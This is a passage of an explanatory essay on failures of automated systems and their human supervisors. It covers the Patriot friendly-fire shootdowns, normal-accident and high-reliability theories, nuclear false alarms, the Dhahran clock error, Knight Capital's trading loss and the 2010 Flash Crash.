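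Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and a radar track can be ambiguous, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to manage each step. The Army believed the mode had worked well, although a later section covers a fatal Patriot failure in that war. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about relying on the automatic mode, but he couldn't persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

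On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's computer had classed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft hadn't answered the battery's electronic identification signal. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry. The inquiry also found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace.

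Commanders then wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

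The officer could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. At an average speed of 1,000 metres a second, a missile reaches an aircraft 20 kilometres away in 20 seconds. In that time the officer would have had to realise that a launcher had fired and that there was no ballistic missile. Hawley considered the reprimand unfair, because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

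That training is the subject of *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an analysis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It cites criticism that the Army taught rote drills at the expense of judgment, and that crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. It reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot. This seems to describe the Tornado incident, since Hawley describes the F/A-18 launch as automatic. The Army apparently shot down one aircraft with a human in the loop and the other with a human on the loop, less than two weeks apart.

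Patriot fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, and two of them (18%) hit friendly aircraft. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put the number of coalition flights at about 41,000, so the system shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. Patriot rarely misidentified friendly aircraft as threats, but real threats were so rare that these few errors made up a large share of its engagements. Crews could therefore watch thousands of aircraft pass safely and see no reason to doubt the next alarm.

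### Hawley's conclusion and the Army's changes

Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated system. He also questioned how much training would be enough. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision under those conditions. The US had long required its air defence systems to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if someone was sitting at the console.

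The Army ignored Hawley's warnings, so he has an interest in showing that he was right. But he made them 11 years before the shootdowns, and he reports that a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the warnings had predicted everything that happened. He thinks automatic fire is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, so he doesn't oppose it in general.

After 2003, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley calls perhaps the most important change. It increased oversight of decisions to fire. Training now included incidents like the two shootdowns, and instructors taught crews how to question the system's classification of a track. But the Army didn't make training much longer, and it still routinely moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

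After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, went further and barred batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another mistaken shot much less likely, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask for permission. Hawley writes that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

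### How the Navy uses Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against aircraft and missiles, and can fire with or without a person's approval. The CSET analysis compares the Navy's use of Aegis with the Army's use of Patriot, a similar system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, while the Navy preferred people to make the decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode.

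The services also taught different attitudes to the equipment. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the electronic identification system might be faulty. If an aircraft didn't answer, it told crews to send as many of their own aircraft as possible to check, which gave them information that didn't depend on the ship's equipment. But if time was short, the manual told them to assume the aircraft was hostile.

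The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, but in 1988 an Aegis crew, on the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner that the system had correctly identified as civilian (see the next section). The comparison shows that doctrine and training affect which mistakes a crew makes. It doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer, because the Vincennes killed nearly 300 people, compared with three in the Patriot shootdowns.

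### Mistakes people make without automation

People also fire on their own side without direction from an automated system. In March 2026 a piloted fighter reportedly shot down three US F-15Es over Kuwait. The CSET analysis lists a third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot in 2003, in which an American pilot mistook a battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. A person chose the target in both cases, although pilots also use radar and electronic identification.

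These cases weaken the argument for replacing automated weapons with people, but they don't show that a person supervising a machine makes it safer. That requires comparing the supervised machine with the machine alone, which Skitka's experiment roughly allows. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, so it would have scored 88 if connected directly to the buttons. Students supervising it scored 89. They corrected about six of its 12 failures but got five events wrong that it had got right.

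The students caught six failures and introduced five, so putting a person in the loop helped only slightly. But how serious the mistakes are also matters. If the failures they caught would have killed someone and the ones they introduced were trivial, the students would have been well worth having.

### When supervision works

A supervisor needs enough time to understand a situation and then press a button. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown could work if operators could leave a process alone for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they shouldn't build the plant. Commanders of fast weapons can still use their judgment beforehand, by choosing the mode and the area, but they have to know what the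 machine will do next. The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" either didn't know what the machine would do next or forgot.

The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. A person who sees only the computer's classification is like a tank alarm that shares a sensor with the automatic shutoff, because one fault disables both. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have learned from a link to other units that a friendly aircraft was returning to base. Where no second source exists, supervisors can at least record their own judgment before they see the machine's.

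Practice has to include the machine's failures. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so she recommended teaching general ways of solving problems instead of set responses. Hawley likewise wanted crews to train on difficult cases and build trust in the system gradually, by learning from experience when it was right.

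Finally, supervisors need the authority to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overseers must know they may override the system, and that doing so must not hurt their careers, as it could if their employer measures how many cases they process. A Patriot crew could refuse a shot, but the Army had taught them not to question the system, and they believed that hesitating might get them killed.

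An organisation can test its supervisors by showing them errors it already knows about and counting how many they catch, much as technicians test a trip. A supervisor who catches 30 errors out of 30 probably misses fewer than 1 in 10, by the rule used earlier for clean records. Bainbridge warned against planting failures in a working system, because operators would stop trusting it. Simulators and trials avoid that problem. The Army runs trials when it upgrades Patriot's software. Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in these trials, particularly when events departed from the script.

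## Whether good organisation can prevent accidents in complex systems

Better-trained crews might have prevented the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems even the best-run organisation would eventually have a serious accident. Researchers who had spent time on US aircraft carriers disagreed, because they had watched young crews do dangerous work with very few mistakes. If Perrow is right, training and supervision can make some accidents rarer, but the only way to rule them out is to redesign the system or stop running it.

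### Normal accident theory

Perrow developed the theory in a 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*. By "normal" he meant inherent in the system, even if rare. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary, argues roughly as follows:

1. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators.
2. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of them, so those people need freedom to use their own judgment.
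3. In a tightly coupled system, failures spread too fast for discussion, and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. The organisation therefore needs central control.
4. No organisation can fully provide both local freedom and central control.
5. So a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sometimes have an accident that its organisation can't prevent.

Counting supports the second premise. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that could fail together and 161,700 groups of three. Engineers could perhaps study every pair, but not every group of three. The fourth premise is the most disputed, and Perrow writes only that it is difficult and "perhaps impossible" for a system to be centralised and decentralised at once.

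The theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong at once, though operators could easily have handled any one alone, and three had happened before. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours later hadn't seen what the others had missed. But he also says the company hadn't tried very hard to prevent accidents, so the case can't show that a careful company would have failed too.

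Most factory automation falls outside the theory. On Perrow's chart, assembly lines and most other manufacturing have simple interactions and some slack, while nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft are complex and tightly coupled. Redesign can make a system safer by making it less complex or less tightly coupled. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft apart in narrow lanes. Where a system could kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow recommended redesigning it in this way, running it on a much smaller scale, or abandoning it.

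### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) tried to explain why so little went wrong on aircraft carriers. Jets take off and land on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and live bombs, and almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months.

They found that the crew switched between central and local control. The Navy is a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop everything if they see a serious danger, without asking a superior. Nobody punishes a sailor who turns out to be wrong. The psychologist Karl Weick explained that an organisation could combine the two kinds of control by using training and culture to give everyone the same priorities, so that people acting alone would tend to make the decision their superiors would have made.

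The crew also checked each other's work constantly. When a jet lands, its hook catches a cable, and teams in separate compartments must set four engines to suit the jet's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people may listen in, ready to react to anything unusual. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 of these landings with no recorded case of an aircraft being lost because of a wrong setting. By the rule used earlier for clean records, the risk of such a loss was probably below 1 in 83,000 landings.

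This performance depended on practice. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to its crew and equipment rise. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on this research, lists the resulting advice, including independent channels for making decisions, authority for the people closest to a danger, continual training, and learning from near misses.

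*Organizing for Reliability* cautions that the original studies covered units such as flight operations, which may not represent the larger organisation. For example, a navy might run a flight deck well but buy bad software.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. He chose nuclear weapons as a hard test of Perrow's theory, since the forces that handle them have strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no accidental nuclear war has happened.

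US satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and radars then track the missile itself as an independent check. In 1979, NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, analysed most of this data in Colorado. It sent the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers.

False signs of attack were routine. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) count 147 conferences to assess possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, nearly two a week. Officers held four conferences at the next level, which brings in more senior people, and had never held one at the final level, which brings in the president.

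On 9 November 1979, screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow reached the live display and produced the false attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Satellite data exposed the error after six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

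Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes those reports as a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that investigators had been unable to reproduce the exact fault after four months. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment was changing zeros to twos at random. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles in the same format as a real warning, so a single wrong digit could make a test look like an attack.

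Within minutes, officers concluded that the warning was false. The numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the satellites and radars that reported directly to SAC showed nothing. But the Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The error happened again three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call Carter when he learned it was false. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to 3 June 1980.

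A similar false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Soviet leaders were already afraid of a surprise attack. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, had said that the agency's main objective was not to miss preparations for such an attack.

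The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* describes Petrov's reasoning. He knew that the system was new and had faults, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Operators watching the satellite image couldn't see a missile, but it was probably too early for radar to confirm anything. Petrov reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

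### Two readings of the same alarms

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people caught the machine's mistake. They denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts but promised that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action.

High-reliability research supports this reading. The officers had a second source of information and the training to doubt the first. The organisation also learned, as ten fighters had taken off in November 1979 but none did in June 1980. NORAD then added a screen showing what it was sending to other command posts, and changed the line test so it no longer resembled a warning. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should check the sensors before alerting bomber crews. GAO, Congress's audit agency,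 described a new site where engineers could test software away from the live system.

Sagan thought the armed forces had learned much less than this. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape had been simulating a launch from Cuba when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. Seventeen years later, test data again looked like an attack. Officials blamed a tape and a chip, which Sagan saw as a way of avoiding harder questions about how they had organised the system.

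Other evidence supports him. GAO had warned the Air Force about serious problems with NORAD's computers, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of these alarms. In 1985 GAO told Congress that the false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Fixing the problems behind the alarms cost more than $16 million, compared with 46 cents for the chip.

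Sagan also worried about what would happen if two alarms coincided. One of the four serious alerts in 1979 and 1980 followed a real Soviet training launch. If four alarms, each lasting ten minutes, occurred at random times in a year, any two would overlap if they started within ten minutes of each other. With six possible pairs, the chance of an overlap would be about 6 × 20 / 525,600, or 1 in 4,400. But in a political crisis both sides move forces, run more systems at full capacity and expect the worst, which makes alarms more likely to coincide and officers more likely to believe them.

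Safeguards can create danger. In the 1960s the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept a bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if SAC lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber carried nuclear weapons, and in January 1968 it crashed a few miles from the base. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, SAC would have seen signs of an attack, even though the flights were meant to help it interpret such signs.

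Petrov's decision also supports both readings. He used expert judgment under pressure, much as high-reliability researchers recommend. But his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his log, and a different officer might have passed the warning on.

Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that US warning failures had continued after 1980 but hadn't triggered alert measures. This suggests the organisation couldn't prevent false warnings but got better at limiting their effects. That is a success, but it offers little reassurance about a combination of failures nobody has seen yet.

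### Whether either theory could be refuted

The absence of an accidental nuclear war can't settle the argument. The first missile warning radars date from about 1960, and by the rule for clean records, 65 years without an accidental war are consistent with a risk as high as about 1 in 20 a year.

Perrow's theory is also hard to test against accidents that have happened. He excludes the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he excludes the Fukushima nuclear disaster too. Rochlin and colleagues, who were arguing against him, thought Bhopal and Chernobyl did meet his criteria. Investigators nearly always find that someone made a mistake, so a supporter of the theory can explain away almost any accident as preventable. A long period without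 accidents doesn't refute the theory either, because Perrow expects normal accidents to be rare.

The high-reliability view has a similar problem. Karlene Roberts defined a high-reliability organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but didn't. Dulac, Marais and Leveson object in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would qualify. If an organisation loses the label after an accident, the claim that such organisations avoid accidents is true by definition.

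Researchers can test both theories if they classify organisations before counting accidents. Perrow cites a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported his theory. To test the high-reliability view, researchers would choose organisations by their practices, then compare their later accident rates with those of other organisations doing the same work.

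### Safety as a control problem

Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because he treats redundancy, meaning spare equipment and extra checks, as the only engineering remedy. They agree that redundancy can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of metal fitted as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But engineers can also remove a hazard or simplify a design. Nor do engineers need to predict every cause of an accident to reduce the harm, since lifeboats help whatever makes a ship sink.

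This criticism is partly unfair, because Perrow recommends simpler and more loosely coupled designs. He and his critics disagree about how often engineers can achieve them at an acceptable cost.

Dulac and colleagues mainly object that the high-reliability research studied relatively simple systems that their operators understood well. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct a mistake. In peacetime an aircraft carrier can delay flights, and safety rarely conflicts with its mission. NASA, by contrast, couldn't wait until it understood everything, and the space shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among just over 4,000 of its most critical components.

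They also argue that carriers perform worse under combat stress and cite the grounding of the Enterprise. That example doesn't fit, because Rochlin and colleagues place the grounding off San Diego and suggest that a demanding training exercise contributed to it. The grounding is better evidence that pressure can weaken safety even in peacetime.

More fundamentally, they argue that a reliable part can be unsafe, as the Mars Polar Lander's software was. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller, whether a person or a program, issues commands based on a model of the system and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents happen when nothing enforces the system's safety limits.

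To find weaknesses, engineers first list the hazards and the limits that would prevent them. They then map who or what gives each order (the controller) and what feedback that controller receives. For each order, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, stopped too soon or applied for too long. Finally, they ask what could lead the controller to make each mistake.

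In June 1980, the order sending bomber crews to their aircraft was the dangerous one. An engineer could have asked how NORAD would know if it was sending SAC a false warning, and found that it couldn't, because its staff couldn't see their own outgoing messages. The engineer wouldn't have needed to predict that a particular chip would fail. A new screen later fixed the problem by showing staff the messages.

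This explanation of accidents is no easier to refute than the other two, because people can describe almost any accident afterwards as a failure of control. A better test is whether engineers who use the method find dangerous flaws that other methods miss. The method also can't determine how much risk an organisation should accept, which Dulac and colleagues regard as partly a moral and political question.

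### Accidents that begin in procurement

Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the debate between Perrow and the high-reliability researchers focuses on how armed forces run their systems and neglects how they buy them. Under the "waterfall" method, a contractor writes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the software, in that order. Users get little say until the end, when changes are slow and expensive.

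On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat.

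Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had wanted such an indicator in the mid-1970s. He had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, and recalls screaming at his boss when they argued about the indicator. According to Jaffe, the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours.

Aegis may also have moved the airliner to a new track number without alerting the crew. If so, when the crew asked about the old number, they would have received data on a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. This unexpected combination fits Perrow's theory well. Ding replies that developers should have foreseen the risk of changing track numbers automatically and could at least have added an alert. The Navy's 153-page investigation report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which fits Perrow's observation that investigators usually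 blame operators first.

The USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. The captain had put the steering system into backup mode, which let several stations take control, and the crew lost track of which station controlled what. The system used touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and sailors had regularly disabled the screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The Navy hadn't consulted its own specialists in designing equipment for people to use, and it surveyed its crews only after the collision. The crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

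The crew was also exhausted and poorly trained, as high-reliability researchers might expect. But Ding points out that the captain habitually used backup mode, partly because he didn't understand some of the automation, and that this removed built-in safeguards. High-reliability researchers value experienced people who can depart from procedure, but here doing so made an accident more likely.

For contrast, Ding describes the evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which repeatedly revised its programs with advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team worked with users to make several fixes within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission and that a failure would have been less serious than in the other cases. He also doubts that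 continual revision suits systems such as nuclear command and control.

We can't tell from the accidents how much the waterfall method raises risk, because it was the usual method for US military software, including systems that never had a comparable accident. Perrow warns that investigators blame the conditions they find at an accident without checking how many other places had the same conditions and no accident. Ding's argument is most convincing for the McCain, where sailors had already found a fault in the controls and were working around it.

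### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery should have engaged the missile but didn't fire, because its software was searching the wrong part of the sky.

The battery's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as 1/3 does in decimal. The computer kept only the first 23 binary places, which made its value too small by a fraction of 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. The battery had been running for 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, so the error in its time was

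360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ = 360,000 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud flies at about 1,700 metres a second, so it travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the software predicts where a missile will appear next and ignores everything outside that area. Israeli data showed that the area shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, it would shift by 50% after 20 hours, enough for the battery to lose the missile, and by 250% after 100 hours.

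The rounding error alone should have been harmless. To track a missile, the software needs the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains why the errors didn't cancel. Programmers adapting Patriot to fast missiles had written a more accurate way to convert the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they had inserted it in only some of them. The software therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one. If the pulses arrived at times t₁ and t₂, and ε is 2⁻²⁰, it calculated

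t₂ − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁.

The extra term, εt₁, grows for as long as the battery runs. A partial improvement had turned a negligible error into a dangerous one.

Crews could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The Army's Patriot office received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long was too long, because officials assumed nobody ran a battery long enough to cause a problem. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO reports that Army officials attributed the delay to wartime transport, while Ding says that specialists hadn't made the fix a priority.

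Ding argues that the Patriot failure was not a normal accident, because engineers understood the fault and had already written a fix. He also blames the gap between the contractor and the users. The designers expected Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at a time, but the Army kept it in fixed positions against Scuds.

But Ding goes too far in saying that better organisation within the Army couldn't have prevented the failure. The Patriot office had enough data to work out the 20-hour limit and could have included it in its message. US commanders had also chosen not to attach data recorders because they feared causing a shutdown, while the Israelis used them and found the problem. High-reliability research is meant to prevent such failures to learn and share information. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all, so the battery might not have saved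 the soldiers even with an accurate clock.

### Which constraints each theory favours

| Theory | Should help most | Should help least |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Simpler designs, more slack, smaller operations | More alarms and backups |
| High reliability | Constant practice, independent checks, local authority to stop work | Rigid rules that leave no room for judgment |
| Safety as control | Limits on dangerous actions, with feedback on whether they hold | More reliable parts that can still interact dangerously |
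| Ding's software theory | Early and repeated trials with users | Training people to cope with a bad design |

The clearest conflict is over backups. The petrol tank's separate sensor made an overflow much less likely, and the worst it could do was close a valve unnecessarily. The bomber at Thule, however, could have caused the false warning it was there to prevent. An organisation adding a safeguard therefore needs to consider what could happen if the safeguard failed, including whether the failure could be mistaken for the danger it guards against.

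The value of local authority also depends on what people can do with it. A sailor who stops flights on a carrier usually makes the ship safer, so a mistaken stop does little harm. But the McCain's captain used his authority to bypass safeguards. Giving everyone the power to stop a system makes most sense when stopping is safe, which it often isn't in air defence.

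## Large losses from simple automation acting at speed

Ordinary software can do great damage when it acts faster than people can find a fault, or when one fault reaches many computers at once. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program and lost more than $460 million. The program used no machine learning and only sent orders to stock exchanges.

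### Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the failure. Knight's router received customers' orders (parent orders) and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until each parent order was filled. An old router function called Power Peg used a counter to tell when a parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and never tested whether Power Peg still worked after the move.

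In July 2012 Knight Capital wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an older function in Knight's order router, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determined which function the router ran. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody did. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders triggered the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

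Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders after the exchanges had filled the parent order. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 19,000 trades per order.

Knight's staff could have found the mistake before the market opened. Between 8:01 and the 9:30 open, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

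Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but the account holding them also collected trades from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and the router went on trading while technicians looked for the problem. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

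The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, or $170,000 a second. Simply disconnecting the router after five minutes might have saved about $400 million.

An automatic limit would have made the loss much smaller. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought by mistake and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. That is $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. The account where these positions collected had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed within the first second at the average rate. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the router. Someone had to remember it while watching a screen that didn't show it and that fell behind when trading was heavy. If the limit had blocked further orders, and the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000. A $100 million limit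 would have kept the loss to about $7 million.

Knight knew how to build such a limit, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically after losing too much. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test after the market reopened and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

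An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to automatically block orders that exceeded preset capital limits, and it applied to Knight well before August 2012. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, in the first case brought under the rule. The penalty was under 3% of what the failure had already cost the firm, which merged with a rival within a year. So Knight bore most of the harm itself and still hadn't guarded against it, which counts against the assumption that firms foresee such losses.

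It is hard to tell how many accidents these pre-trade limits have prevented since, but they clearly fail when firms set them too loosely. National Law Review reports that the SEC later fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million over failed trading controls. One of the firm's limits allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day.

### The Flash Crash

Knight's losses came from one firm's mistake, but on 6 May 2010 many firms' programs together made the US stock market fall and recover within about half an hour, even though they did roughly what their owners wanted. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close.

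Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their final report, in the CFTC's collection *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, begins with a large investor that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The investor's program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price.

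Tying sales to volume is normally cautious, because high volume suggests plenty of buyers. That afternoon, volume was misleading because high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they made about half of all trades but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. For example, if the market trades 50,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If high-frequency traders double the volume by trading among themselves, the program sells 9,000, although no new buyer has arrived.

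Arbitrage programs, which profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Many firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved sharply, which protected each firm but removed buyers from the market. By 2:45 p.m. buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. Some shares had no serious buyers left and traded for a cent.

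At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

### What caused the crash

CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton found "no one culprit" in the official report. In *Crash Cart* (2010), he pointed to bad news from Europe and a shortage of buyers earlier in the day, but also wrote that the big sale put the markets into shock.

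During the 13 minutes of rapid decline, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, while investors buying to hold bought only about 50,000. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in that time, slightly more than the difference. It then sold the other 40,000 or so in a few minutes while prices were recovering. A sale of that size evidently did no harm when there were enough buyers, so an explanation of the decline has to account for why the buyers had left.

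The economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that trading had been unusually one-sided for at least an hour before the crash. They thought that firms that normally buy from anyone who wants to sell had withdrawn because they were losing money to better-informed traders. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this because they found that the measure used in that argument peaked only after the crash. High-frequency traders seem to have worsened the fall but not started it, since they held too few contracts to account for the selling.

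In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with using a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty the next year. Prosecutors said his orders contributed to the 2010 flash crash, but he had done the same on many other days without a crash, so he was at most one cause among several.

### Trading halts

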